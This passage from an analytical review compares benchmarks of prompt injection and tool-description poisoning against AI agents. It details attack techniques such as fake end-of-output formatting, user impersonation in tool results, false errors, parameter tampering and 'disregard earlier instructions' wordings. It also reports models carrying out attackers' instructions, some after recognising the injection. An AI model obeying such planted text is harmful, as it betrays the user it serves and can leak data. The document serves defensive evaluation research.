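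The current version has 2,688 scenarios, 365 of which are controls without a conflict. McCauley and colleagues ran each scenario five times on 32 configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Mean compliance was 84.6% in the system-over-user track and 69.6% in the user-over-tool track.

They sort the scenarios into seven categories, according to what the higher-ranked party requires.

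| Category | Requirement | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format contract | Language, wording and layout of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Content fidelity | Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Disclosure control | Keeping information from people who shouldn't have it | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Capability authorisation | Taking only permitted actions | 71.0% | 77.7% |
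| Parameter authorisation | Using permitted inputs and targets in those actions | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Semantic boundary | Staying within permitted topics and attitudes | 93.8% | Not tested |
| Task integrity | Keeping to the user's goal and its necessary steps | Not tested | 66.6% |

The 15-point gap between the tracks is weaker evidence than it looks that models give developers' instructions more weight than users'. Each track has one category that the other lacks. Across the five shared categories the gap is about 12 points, and it falls to about 7 if the format rules are excluded. The scenarios also differ within each category. In the first track, the system prompt states the rule explicitly, for example that a certain word must not appear. In the second, the user usually asks only for a summary, and the model has to infer that the user wouldn't want it in capital letters.

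Most of the user-over-tool scenarios begin with the tool call already made and its result in the transcript, which guarantees the model sees the planted instruction. The others use simulated coding, shopping and health-support agents that choose their own tool calls. These agents made the call that exposed them to the instruction in 98.3% of cases, so very few passes can come from models that never encountered the attack.

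Models passed 96.6% of the control cases in the first track and 98.3% in the second, so a model that fails a conflict scenario can usually do the underlying task. The clearest case is Qwen 3 235B, which passed 97.9% of the user-over-tool controls but upheld the user's requirements in only 5.4% of the conflicts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 100% in the same conflicts, and the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.0%. McCauley and colleagues tested the models on a fixed set of instructions generated from templates, so an attacker who can keep trying new wordings might still succeed against a model with a perfect score.

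A model passes a user-over-tool scenario if it doesn't follow the planted instruction, and it generally doesn't have to finish the user's task. A very cautious model could therefore score well by refusing to do anything. To check for this, McCauley and colleagues had a judge model examine 10,000 passing replies. The judge rated 79% as fully completing the task and another 17% as substantially completing it, so refusal accounts for little of the overall compliance.

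**Delivery variants.** The benchmark presents each planted instruction in four ways. The plainest adds it to the end of the tool's real content, and models resisted it 75.4% of the time. The second adds formatting that imitates the end of the tool's output, so that the instruction seems to come from outside it, and models resisted 69.6% of the time. The third also acknowledges the real content first, which made no difference on average. The fourth also asks the model to put the user's task aside, and models resisted 64.0% of the time.

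Models reacted in opposite ways to the different versions of the attack, which the averages don't show. Grok 4.20 with reasoning resisted the plain version 50.6% of the time and the fourth version 77.2%. The fourth version openly asks the model to abandon its task, which may have made the attack easier to recognise. A benchmark that presents its attacks in only one way could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

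**Warnings.** The system prompt also gives one of three levels of warning about tools. With no warning, mean compliance with the user was 63.4%. A brief instruction to treat tool outputs as untrusted raised it to 69.3%, and a detailed explanation of prompt injection raised it to 76.2%. The overall figure of 69.6% averages the three levels, so 63.4% is the relevant figure for a host that gives its model no warning.

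Again the models differed widely. The reasoning version of Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite began almost level, at 31.0% and 31.6%, but with the detailed warning Grok reached 88.9% and Nova only 35.2%. Qwen 3 235B didn't improve at all. Apparently Grok could already tell the planted instructions from the user's but needed a principal to say which to follow. The other two either couldn't tell them apart or ignored the warning as well. Researchers have tried other prompt and training remedies, but even this simple one shows that how a model ranks its sources depends partly on the host.

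In the system-over-user track, the scoring produced an odd result as the system prompt's wording got stronger. Compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt added clauses against attempts to override its rule, then fell to 85.0% when it also prescribed an exact refusal. At that level, a model had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal to count as compliant. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, and the score alone can't show whether it broke the rule more often or just refused in its own words.

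### Harmless and harmful requests

In the user-over-tool track, models kept to format requirements 49.8% of the time and to disclosure requirements 80.3% of the time. Results varied even more between individual scenarios. Models resisted 94.0% of the time when a planted instruction asked a health-support agent to close other people's open tickets, but only 45.9% of the time when one asked for the reply in a different language. These differences suggest that models don't simply rank users above tools, because the content of the request would then matter less.

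One explanation is safety training. Developers train models not to leak private data or run unknown commands, so a model may refuse to do so whoever asks. Its refusal would then not show how it ranks its user and its tools. To separate the effect of safety training from that of the request's source, McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that are harmless in isolation, but they concede that some of the requested actions may overlap with what providers train their models to refuse.

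The format scenarios have the opposite problem. A user who asks for a summary of their emails hasn't said anything about emoji, so a model that adds one because of an instruction in a tool result has followed both instructions, as with the copy of Ana's email that goes to the archive. The disclosure scenarios often have the same structure, but the model can more easily infer that the user would object. The low score for format may therefore be partly due to models finding no conflict, while some of the high score for disclosure may come from models that would refuse the request whoever made it.

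Putting the same request in the user's message would help to separate these explanations. If a model sends the file list to an outside address when the user requests it but not when the request appears in a web page, it is ranking its sources, whereas if it refuses in both cases, it is applying a rule about file lists. Without that comparison, the middle categories are probably the best guide to precedence. Task integrity, at 66.6%, includes attempts to stop a tool call that the user's task requires, and the model can't comply with those attempts and also complete the task.

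Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found a related pattern in seven models. They compared three kinds of planted instruction. The baseline kind asked for a fixed outcome. The second asked for a nearly correct answer with a wrong detail, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. The third asked for a nearly correct answer that was harmful, such as an announcement that also gave out the organiser's private phone number. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. In language tasks, attacks seeking wrong answers succeeded more often than the baseline by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For attacks seeking harmful answers, the difference was only 1.7 to 17.3 points.

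Meta-SecAlign-70B was specially trained to resist prompt injection. The baseline attacks succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, the harmful ones 18.4% and the merely wrong ones 36.7%. A wrong starting time can also do real damage, so the important difference may be between requests that look harmful and requests that look ordinary, such as one to change the recipient of a sales summary.

The pattern isn't universal. In IH-Benchmark, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 upheld more format requirements than the non-reasoning version (52.8% against 3.6%) but fewer disclosure requirements (46.7% against 87.9%). Which version seems better at putting its user first therefore depends on whether the test covers harmless formatting requests or disclosure. For the same reason, the Harness-IF ranking is limited evidence about attacks, because all of its conflicts were over style.

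### From tool results to tool descriptions

IH-Benchmark plants its instructions only in tool results, so its scores may not hold for the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply. The first reason is that the two can have different role labels. Laddha and colleagues report that the chat format of the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss models writes tool definitions into the system or developer turn. The model can therefore receive the tool list and the system prompt together even if the host keeps them separate. Training a model to distrust text under the tool label wouldn't necessarily make it distrust tool descriptions in the system or developer turn.

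Laddha and colleagues found some indirect evidence that this position matters. They compared a developer's rule in the real system message with the same rule in a user message, where a line of text named the developer as its source. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model in every setting followed the rule less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. In format tasks, which offered the model no task tools, there was no such drop. The tool definitions next to the rule may have weakened it, but the system message also has a different role label, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

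Order is another reason, since a tool description normally comes before the user's request and a tool result after it. A model that favors later text would probably resist planted instructions better in descriptions than in results, but a model that gives special weight to the system turn might do the reverse. So no single correction would turn a score for tool results into a score for tool descriptions.

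IH-Benchmark's warnings to distrust tool outputs wouldn't transfer easily to tool descriptions either, because a host that gave the same warning about descriptions might stop its own tools from working. Even for tool outputs, McCauley and colleagues allow for delegated authority, as when a developer tells the model to obey an authenticated permission checker.

Harness-IF places its rules in tool descriptions, and its fitted strengths imply that the user's instruction beats them about three times in four. But those rules are harmless ones about style, and the result comes from a pilot with older models. The instructions that MCPTox plants in tool descriptions would do real damage if a model followed them.

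## Benchmarks that plant instructions in tool descriptions

MCPTox was the first large benchmark of harmful instructions in tool descriptions, and many later studies reuse its cases or compare their results with it. Its first version appeared in August 2025, and Wang and colleagues published it at the AAAI conference in March 2026. The models it covers, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so its attack success rates are a poor guide to current products.

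### How MCPTox works

Wang and colleagues took 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers. Each test case pairs an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, whose description contains a harmful instruction. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 drafted the cases from a few examples. The researchers then checked by hand that one of the server's legitimate tools could carry out the harmful action, and that any parameter the attack changed existed.

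| Attack type | The user's request | What the description asks for | Cases | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit function hijacking | Something the poisoned tool itself offers, such as the time | A call to another tool first, for example to read a private key | 224 | 36.7% |
| Implicit function hijacking | Something a legitimate tool does, such as creating a file | An extra call to a legitimate tool beforehand | 548 | 26.7% |
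| Parameter tampering | Something a legitimate tool does, such as emailing a named person | A different value for one of that tool's inputs, such as the recipient | 725 | 46.7% |

The three counts sum to 1,497, but the AAAI abstract gives 1,348 cases and the first version of the paper gives 1,312. A later study that reuses the data also reports 1,497. The 36.7% average for explicit hijacking is doubtful, because a plain average of the paper's detailed results is about 31%. The same calculation roughly reproduces the other two averages, so the order of the three types still holds.

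In each trial the model sees the poisoned tool alongside the server's real ones, reads the user's request and responds once. The response gets one of four labels. It is a *success* if the model calls a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action, and *ignored* if the model simply does what the user asked. If the model calls the poisoned tool itself, the label is *direct execution*, and if it declines to act, the label is *refused*. The attack success rate is then

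ASR = *N*<sub>success</sub> / *N*<sub>valid</sub>

where *N*<sub>valid</sub> leaves out unusable responses.

Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 34.3%. It refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. Attacks failed mostly because the model ignored the planted instruction. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool, which would still be risky in a real deployment.

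These averages combine three wordings of each attack: a plain one, one inside a tag marking it as important, and one that starts by telling the model to disregard earlier instructions. The two additions raised the ASR by an average of only 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the tag reduced the ASR of parameter tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, while telling the model to disregard earlier instructions raised it to 53.7%. If Wang and colleagues had used only the tagged wording, Claude would have looked like one of the safest models they tested.

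### What parameter tampering shows about precedence

Parameter tampering contradicts the user's request more directly than the two kinds of hijacking do, yet it succeeded most often. It is the MCPTox attack most similar to the case in which a tool description contains an instruction to send Ana's email to an archive address. Both kinds of hijacking require an extra step, so a model could follow both the user's request and the planted instruction. MCPTox wouldn't show whether it did, because it records only one tool call and doesn't run it.

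MCPTox puts the poisoned tool description in the system prompt, so a model that ranks system prompts above users might change the recipient without giving any special weight to tool text. The 46.7% may therefore overstate how often models rank tool text above the user.

The descriptions also give reasons for their instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend a plausible justification in every attack. Their example of tampering presents the new recipient as a security measure and threatens a system failure if the model doesn't comply. A model that changes the address may therefore have believed a false claim rather than obeyed an order. MCPTox can't distinguish these cases because it has no version of the attack without the justification.

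Tampering may also be the easiest attack to carry out, because the model only has to change one value in a call it was already going to make, whereas hijacking requires it to find and call a different tool. Wang and colleagues suggest that tampering is harder for a model to notice, since the call still fits what the user wanted. The scoring also favors tampering over explicit hijacking, where the user asks for something the poisoned tool offers and the most natural response, calling that tool, counts as a failed attack. The higher score for tampering therefore doesn't show that models defer to tool descriptions more when the user has contradicted them.

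MCPTox has no control cases either. This hardly matters when the planted value is a stranger's address, which no model would produce by itself, but it matters more for actions a model might take anyway, such as checking a folder before writing to it.

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) re-examined their earlier test of poisoned tool descriptions on four small open-weight models and found serious scoring errors. Their grading program could label a run an attack only if the description was poisoned. It could therefore grade the same user-authorised use of two tools as harmless with a clean description and as a successful attack with a poisoned one. When they graded the behavior alone, 58 supposed attacks turned out to be authorised work. Only four genuine problems remained, three of them transfers of protected data. The effective sample was also much smaller than the 10,200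 runs, because they repeated only 180 distinct requests, with identical results each time.

Their remedy is a check that any study could run on its own scoring. Let *B* be a record of what the model did and let *T* be the condition, either clean or poisoned. A scoring rule *f* should satisfy

*f*(*B*, *T*<sub>clean</sub>) = *f*(*B*, *T*<sub>poisoned</sub>)

so that relabelling the condition never changes the verdict on the same behavior. Ahmed and Abbas note that passing this check doesn't make a measure valid. A study could pass it and still count an ordinary first step as an attack, which is why it needs clean runs as well.

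### Why InjecAgent's attacks failed in descriptions

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that plants harmful instructions in tool results. They moved these instructions into tool descriptions and tested them on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With reasoning on, the InjecAgent attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. With reasoning off, the InjecAgent attacks never succeeded, while MCPTox's succeeded 14.0% of the time.

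The paper attributes this to position and wording. A tool result is the last thing the model has read, so an instruction there is prominent, whereas a tool description is one entry in a long list near the start. InjecAgent's instructions also state only the harmful action, while MCPTox descriptions include when and why to perform it.

Both sets of attacks were in tool descriptions, and MCPTox's still worked, so position can't explain the gap between them. The gap must come from the content of the attacks, and the missing trigger is a likely reason. If a command in a tool's description has no trigger, a model could reasonably take it to apply only when using that tool. It would then have no reason to follow the command if the user's task didn't involve the tool.

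An attack's position may still affect its success. Qwen 3 models favored the later of two conflicting instructions in experiments by Laddha and colleagues, so InjecAgent's attacks might well have done better in tool results. But Wang and colleagues compared the two sets of attacks only in tool descriptions, and they would have needed to test both sets in both places to establish this. Their comparison also used one model in two modes, so it provides little evidence about models that are less sensitive to order.

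The near-zero rates are therefore weak evidence that models distrust tool descriptions. A study that copied attacks from a benchmark of tool results into tool descriptions would probably find very little danger, mainly because the attacks didn't suit descriptions.

### Automatically written descriptions

People wrote or edited all of MCPTox's attacks and adapted none of them to a particular model. In two later studies, a model repeatedly rewrote the poisoned tool description, using a test agent's responses as feedback.

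*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) automated implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but that tool's description leads it to misuse a legitimate one. On MCPTox's 548 cases of implicit hijacking, the average attack success rate across 12 model settings rose from about 37% with the original descriptions to 53% with the rewritten ones. The highest rate was 84.2%.

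That highest figure belongs to GPT-3.5-turbo, by then a very old model. Li and colleagues report that MCPTox's original descriptions already succeeded against it 48.2% of the time, but MCPTox reports 1.2% to 6.8% for the same model and attack type. In the other 11 settings, their results for the original descriptions are within about 11 percentage points of MCPTox's plain-wording results, so something probably differed in how the two teams ran this model. Each setting also had only one run.

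The gain from rewriting varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3 went from 44.8% to 78.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 only went from 66.0% to 66.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.0% to 47.6%. The results are also limited evidence of whose instructions a model puts first, because the attack presents the harmful call as a required step before using the tool the user needs, so a model could again obey both the user and the tool description.

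The second study is more relevant to cases where the user has stated an input value. In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) poisoned the description of a tool that could do the user's task, so that the agent would call it with an input chosen by the attacker. They used 109 tasks from three benchmarks, including 75 from MCPTox. Users in MCPTox state the value they want, such as the path of a file to read, while users in the other two benchmarks (one is MSB, a broader set of MCP attacks) leave it open.

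In their main results, Dai and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it also got past five detectors of malicious descriptions. Attacks succeeded on average 63.8% of the time on the MCPTox tasks, and 93.8% and 81.5% of the time on the other two sets. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower rate on MCPTox to the difficulty of overwriting a value the user has given, which suggests that models give the user's words some precedence.

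The unfiltered results suggest that this effect is fairly small. Without the detectors, the attack succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 88.0% of the MCPTox tasks, compared with 93.8% and 100% on the other two sets. The detectors lowered the MCPTox figure to 72.0% and left the other two unchanged, so for this model much of the gap in the main results comes from the detectors catching more of the MCPTox attacks. The sets also contain different tasks, and the two without stated values have only 34 tasks between them.

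An ASR of 88% against values the user had stated is about the clearest sign in this literature that a tool description can override a user's explicit instruction. However, the result comes from one mid-sized open-weight model, and the attacker could test many versions of the description beforehand. The description also belongs to the tool that the model ends up calling, so a model that lets descriptions govern how their own tools are used, including what inputs they receive, would be especially exposed.

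Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, found some sign of the same effect in 32 hand-written attacks. Instructions in the description of an existing tool, such as a file reader, succeeded 95.2% of the time, versus 82.8% for those in the description of a newly introduced tool. The researchers compare this to people's trust in the familiar. A simpler explanation may be that when a task requires the file reader, the model has to act on its description, but it can do without the new tool.

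### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence comes from Qwen3, whose reasoning mode they could switch on and off. They report that reasoning raised the attack success rate by 27.8 points, which is the figure for the 8-billion-parameter version. The rise was between 22 and 35 points in all four sizes, with a mean of 29.5.

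The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable is weaker. With reasoning on, the ASR was 41.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1% for 14 billion, 58.5% for 32 billion and 50.6% for 235 billion. With reasoning off, the rates were much lower but rose and fell in the same pattern. The paper compares the 8-billion and 32-billion versions, which happen to fit the claim.

Even the effect of reasoning doesn't show that capable models give tool descriptions more authority. An attack succeeds only if the model accepts the planted instruction and carries it out, which often requires finding the right tool and filling in its inputs. A weak model may accept the instruction but fail to carry it out, so its ASR would rise as it became more competent, even if its willingness to obey stayed the same. Once a model can reliably carry out the action, only a change in willingness can change its ASR,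 and better training could raise or lower that willingness.

Liu and colleagues repeated the claim in May 2026 as a "paradox of capability". They ran their attacks on eight models in a sandbox and checked for real effects, such as altered files. GPT-4o complied 99.7% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 89.7% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the most resistant of the eight, 72.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that weaker models sometimes stay safe because they can't follow a complicated attack. But Qwen3 completed 98% of the users' requests, and its low average comes mainly from two of six categories. It ran 15% of the planted system commands and performed 96% of the planted file operations.

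All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study doesn't show how newer ones behave. The models completed between 92% and nearly 100% of the users' requests while also carrying out most of the attacks. Because they generally obeyed both the user and the attacker, the results provide little evidence about whose instructions they put first.

**Newer models.** Shaikh and Montaruli's *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) is the best test of the claim so far. In July 2026, they ran 45 attacks on 18 models through 12 frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. They placed 26 of the attacks in tool descriptions and the rest elsewhere, including in parameter schemas and tool results. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%.

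Anthropic's newer models were far more resistant than its older ones. The attack success rate was 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% for Claude Fable 5. Mistral's newer model was more vulnerable, with a rate of 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 compared with 21.6% for Mistral Large 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 12.4%, and Amazon's Nova Pro was the most vulnerable at 49.7%. Neither the original claim nor its opposite holds across companies. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference depends mostly on how much each company invests in safety training, which is plausible, but they had no measure of that investment.

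Refusals have also become much more common. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 scored runs and cited the poisoned description, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in under 3% of MCPTox cases. However, in four of the ten runs that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Kariyappa and Suh saw the same kind of failure in models' reasoning traces.

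These rates aren't comparable with MCPTox's. About half of the successful attacks were calls to a tool on the malicious server itself, many of which MCPTox would have labelled direct execution and counted as failures. Shaikh and Montaruli also didn't measure whether the models could complete the tasks without an attack, which makes some of the low scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 had an ASR of only 3.6%, which didn't vary between nine of the frameworks. It may have resisted nearly every attack, but a model that made few tool calls of any kind would produce the same result.

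The 51.9% success rate of "parameter binding", the most successful class of attack, is only weak support for MCPTox's finding on parameter tampering, despite the similar names. The 208 scored runs in this class are consistent with a single attack repeated across the 18 models and 12 frameworks, so the rate may reflect that attack's wording more than anything general about parameters.

An experiment on WebMCP, a related protocol through which websites offer tools to agents, also found mixed results for newer models. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) added a malicious tool whose description presented it as a required step in the user's task. GPT-5.4 called it in 78% of runs, slightly more often than the older GPT-4o (72%). Claude Opus 4.6 called it in 38%, about half as often as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (75%).

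Unlike most of these studies, this one has a control for the description. No model called the added tool when its name and description were neutral, so the models weren't just trying every tool. Lee and colleagues attribute an average success rate of 39% to a businesslike name alone, although they also say that the tool in that condition came with a mild warning about skipping it. The planted instruction may therefore account for less of the main result than the neutral control suggests.

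Results for the same model vary so much between benchmarks that comparisons across them are inconclusive. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a study of security mistakes in MCP servers, tested four older GPT models. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest, had the lowest tool-poisoning rate (18.3%) and GPT-4o had the highest (25.1%), but with roughly 215 runs per model, the difference could be due to chance.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | *MCP Pitfall Lab* | Shaikh and Montaruli |
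|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 99.7% | 72% | 25.1% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | – | – | 25.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% | – | – | 3.6% |

The tests use different attacks and definitions of success, and the software around the model also affects the results. Even within Shaikh and Montaruli's study, the attack success rate (ASR) for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 points among nine frameworks with nearly the same average ASR.

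The low rates for recent Claude models come from a single set of tests, so they are better evidence of improvement than a comparison between benchmarks would be. They may still overstate the models' robustness. Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, and they acknowledge that the models' training data may have included similar attacks. The provider's filters also stopped dozens of the Claude Fable 5 runs before the model produced any output, and the ASR excludes those runs.

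Attacks tailored to their target have done much better against some other 2026 models. Dai and colleagues' rewritten descriptions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on 62.7% of the MCPTox tasks, even with the detectors filtering descriptions. On Qwen3.8-27B, MCPTox's old method of tagging the instruction as important still worked 77.4% of the time without the detectors. Dai and colleagues didn't test a Claude model, so it is unclear how well the newest Claude models would resist descriptions written to defeat them.

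## Benchmarks that run real tools on malicious MCP servers

MCPTox ends each trial after the model's first response, so its results describe what a model tried to do. Later benchmarks connect the model to working MCP servers, run the tools it calls, and let it read the results and continue. Researchers can then check whether a file changed and whether the model finished the user's task.

Running the tools also lets a benchmark test instructions that arrive in tool results, which a single-response test can't do. Such an instruction reaches the model partway through its task, as the newest text in its context, and sometimes replaces the data it requested.

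The drawback is that the model's earlier choices now affect whether it reads the planted instruction at all. If *E* is the event that it does and *S* is the attack's success, then

ASR = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*)

where P(*S* | *E*) is the chance of success once the model has read the instruction. Suppose one model calls the malicious tool in every run and obeys it in 40% of them, while another calls it in half its runs and obeys it in 80% of those. Both have an ASR of 40%, but the second model obeys tool text twice as readily.

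### Twelve attacks and three metrics

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025; ICLR 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues ran about 2,000 attacks on each of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers collected 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers, wrote 65 user tasks, and altered copies of the tools to make 405 malicious ones. Most attacks are meant to make the model do damage with another tool, for example by stopping a process, changing a stored phone number or writing an access key to a file. The others are meant to reveal the model's name. After each run, the researchers checked the files, processes or call logs to see whether the attack had worked.

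| Attack type | Where the attacker acts | What the attack does | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Description | Asks for a harmful task before the user's task | 20.2% |
| Out-of-scope parameter | Parameters | Adds an input field for the model's name | 76.5% |
| User impersonation | Result | Poses as the user and sets an urgent new task | 45.7% |
| False error | Result | Makes the harmful task a condition of getting the result | 39.2% |
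| Retrieval injection | A file that an honest tool reads | Presents the harmful task as necessary for the user | 20.0% |
| Prompt injection with user impersonation | Description and result | Asks for the harmful task in both places | 56.1% |
| Prompt injection with false error | Description and result | Asks for the harmful task in both places | 52.9% |
| Name collision with false error | Name and result | Imitates a genuine tool's name, then returns the false error | 14.6% |
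| Preference manipulation with false error | Description and result | Praises the tool, then returns the false error | 30.4% |
| Preference manipulation with user impersonation | Description and result | Praises the tool, then poses as the user | 32.4% |
| Preference manipulation with out-of-scope parameter | Description and parameters | Praises a tool that asks for the model's name | 42.5% |
| Tool transfer with out-of-scope parameter | Result and parameters | Sends the model on to a tool that asks for its name | 53.8% |

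Zhang and colleagues tested name collision, preference manipulation and tool transfer only in combination, because getting a model to call a tool does no damage by itself.

Besides the ASR, they report two other metrics. Performance under attack (PUA) is the share of user tasks completed while the attack was in place, where "completed" means that the agent called the tools the task needed. Net Resilient Performance (NRP) scales the completed tasks down by the share of attacks that failed:

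NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

When instructions were injected into tool descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B completed 39.02% of the user tasks and had an ASR of 4.92%. Its NRP was therefore 39.02% × (1 − 0.0492) = 37.10%.

NRP equals the share of runs in which a model both completed the task and resisted the attack only if those two outcomes are independent, and often they aren't. In the out-of-scope parameter attack, the call that does the user's task also gives away the model's name. Llama 3.1 8B's PUA and ASR were both 46.25% there, so its NRP was 24.86%. But if the same runs account for both figures, the model never completed a task without leaking its name.

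PUA and ASR are more useful separately because they can be used to calculate the minimum share of runs in which a model obeyed both the user and the attacker. At least PUA + ASR − 100% of the runs must combine a completed task with a successful attack. For GPT-5 and injected descriptions, that minimum is 85.90% + 48.85% − 100% = 34.75%. Because GPT-5 did what both parties wanted in these runs, they don't show which party it would put first.

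### Descriptions, results and claimed identity

Zhang and colleagues planted the same harmful tasks in descriptions and results, which makes it possible to compare the two channels within one model.

| Model | Injected description | Result posing as the user | False error | Injected description with false error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% | 95.4% |
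| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 22.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 49.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B followed none of the instructions in tool descriptions but 63.93% of those in tool results that posed as the user. This suggests that it may accept a claim to be the user even in a tool result. That would be a mistake under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, because text in a tool result doesn't gain a user's authority by claiming to come from the user. However, the injected descriptions were also signed in the user's name, so the claimed identity can't fully explain the difference.

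The false error is a closer comparison because it also replaces the real output in a tool result but doesn't claim to come from the user. It succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B 27.21% of the time, so the claimed identity might account for some of the 37-point difference. But the impersonating text also states that the earlier task is finished and the new one is urgent, which could persuade a model that gives no weight to the claimed identity. A better test would change only the supposed sender.

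Position could also matter, since the result is the last thing the model reads. So could the lack of anything else to do. The tool with the injected description still works, and Llama 3.3 70B completed 73.77% of the user tasks in those runs. The impersonating tool returns only the planted text, so the model can't complete the task with it. (For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues don't report PUA for these attacks.)

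Llama 3.3 70B probably didn't overlook the descriptions. The injected description achieved nothing alone, but adding it to the false error raised the attack success rate from 27.2% to 66.2%. Perhaps the model treated the repeated instruction as confirmation. But the same addition lowered Qwen3 8B's rate from 66.6% to 22.1%, so repetition doesn't reliably help the attacker.

GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern to Llama 3.3 70B, following 48.85% of injected tool descriptions but only 0.33% of tool results posing as the user. Role labels could explain this, because MSB puts tool descriptions in the system prompt and OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above tool results. A model that had learned to rank text by its label would reject a tool result posing as the user but might still obey an injected description. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also followed injected descriptions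 more often than results posing as the user, while the other seven models did the reverse.

GPT-5 did worse when the planted instruction came with useful data. In the retrieval attack, a legitimate tool reads a file that contains what the user wants, such as a museum's opening hours, along with an instruction supposedly needed for the visit. GPT-5's ASR was 30%, and it completed 75% of the user tasks. If it read the file only in the runs where it completed the task, the attack succeeded in about 40% of the runs that exposed it to the instruction. This estimate is rough because the retrieval rates are all consistent with only 20 trials per model.

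Some of the best retrieval scores are also weak evidence of resistance, because the model may not have been exposed to the attack. Llama 3.3 70B had an ASR of 0%, but it completed none of the tasks, which required reading the poisoned file, so it probably never saw the instruction.

### Attacks on the host and in the user's message

A model can also fail a security test without having to choose between sources. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 245 cases in areas such as financial analysis and code repository management. Each case contains one of 20 attack types, and the agent can take up to 20 steps. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attack succeeded. The overall attack success rate ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini.

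Attacks on the host had the highest average ASR, at 81.94%, and identity spoofing succeeded in every case against all 13 models. In these attacks, the adversary alters messages before the model reads them. If an adversary rewrote the user's request, for example, the model would receive only the altered version, and even a model that always put its user first would follow it. The high rates show the danger of a compromised host, but they don't measure whether models put their principals' instructions above text delivered by MCP.

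In most of the user-side attacks, the harmful instruction is in the user's own query, so a model is obeying its user if it complies and applying a safety rule if it refuses. The exception is an attack that poisons public data for an agent to retrieve later, but its rates are all 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests that it was tested on only two cases.

About three-quarters of the cases in MCP-SafetyBench involve malicious servers, which makes them more relevant here. Instructions in tool results succeeded 42% of the time on average and 28.57% of the time against GPT-5. That is close to the 30% success rate against GPT-5 for poisoned files in MSB, and far above the 0.33% for tool results that impersonate the user. The impersonation test is therefore probably not good evidence that GPT-5 ignores instructions in tool results. However, the 28.57% figure is consistent with 4 successes in 14 cases,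 so it is imprecise.

Zong and colleagues found that models with higher task success were less resistant to attack (correlation −0.57 across the 13 models). They suggest that models trained to carry out tool calls precisely also carry out the attacker's instructions. Another possible reason is that an agent that gives up early may never reach the poisoned call. Zong and colleagues make a similar point about financial analysis, where agents took longer paths and the average attack success rate was 46.6%, compared with 30.3% in web search.

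### What the host contributes

The host application can change the outcome of an attack by limiting what a model can do. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 attack types, usually 15 times each, on three platforms: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI setup with GPT-4.1, and the coding application Cursor, which chose the model automatically. In the tool-shadowing attack, a second tool's description leads the model to alter the output of a legitimate file check. This attack succeeded in 53.3% of trials on the OpenAI setup, 20% on Claude Desktop and 6.7% on Cursor.

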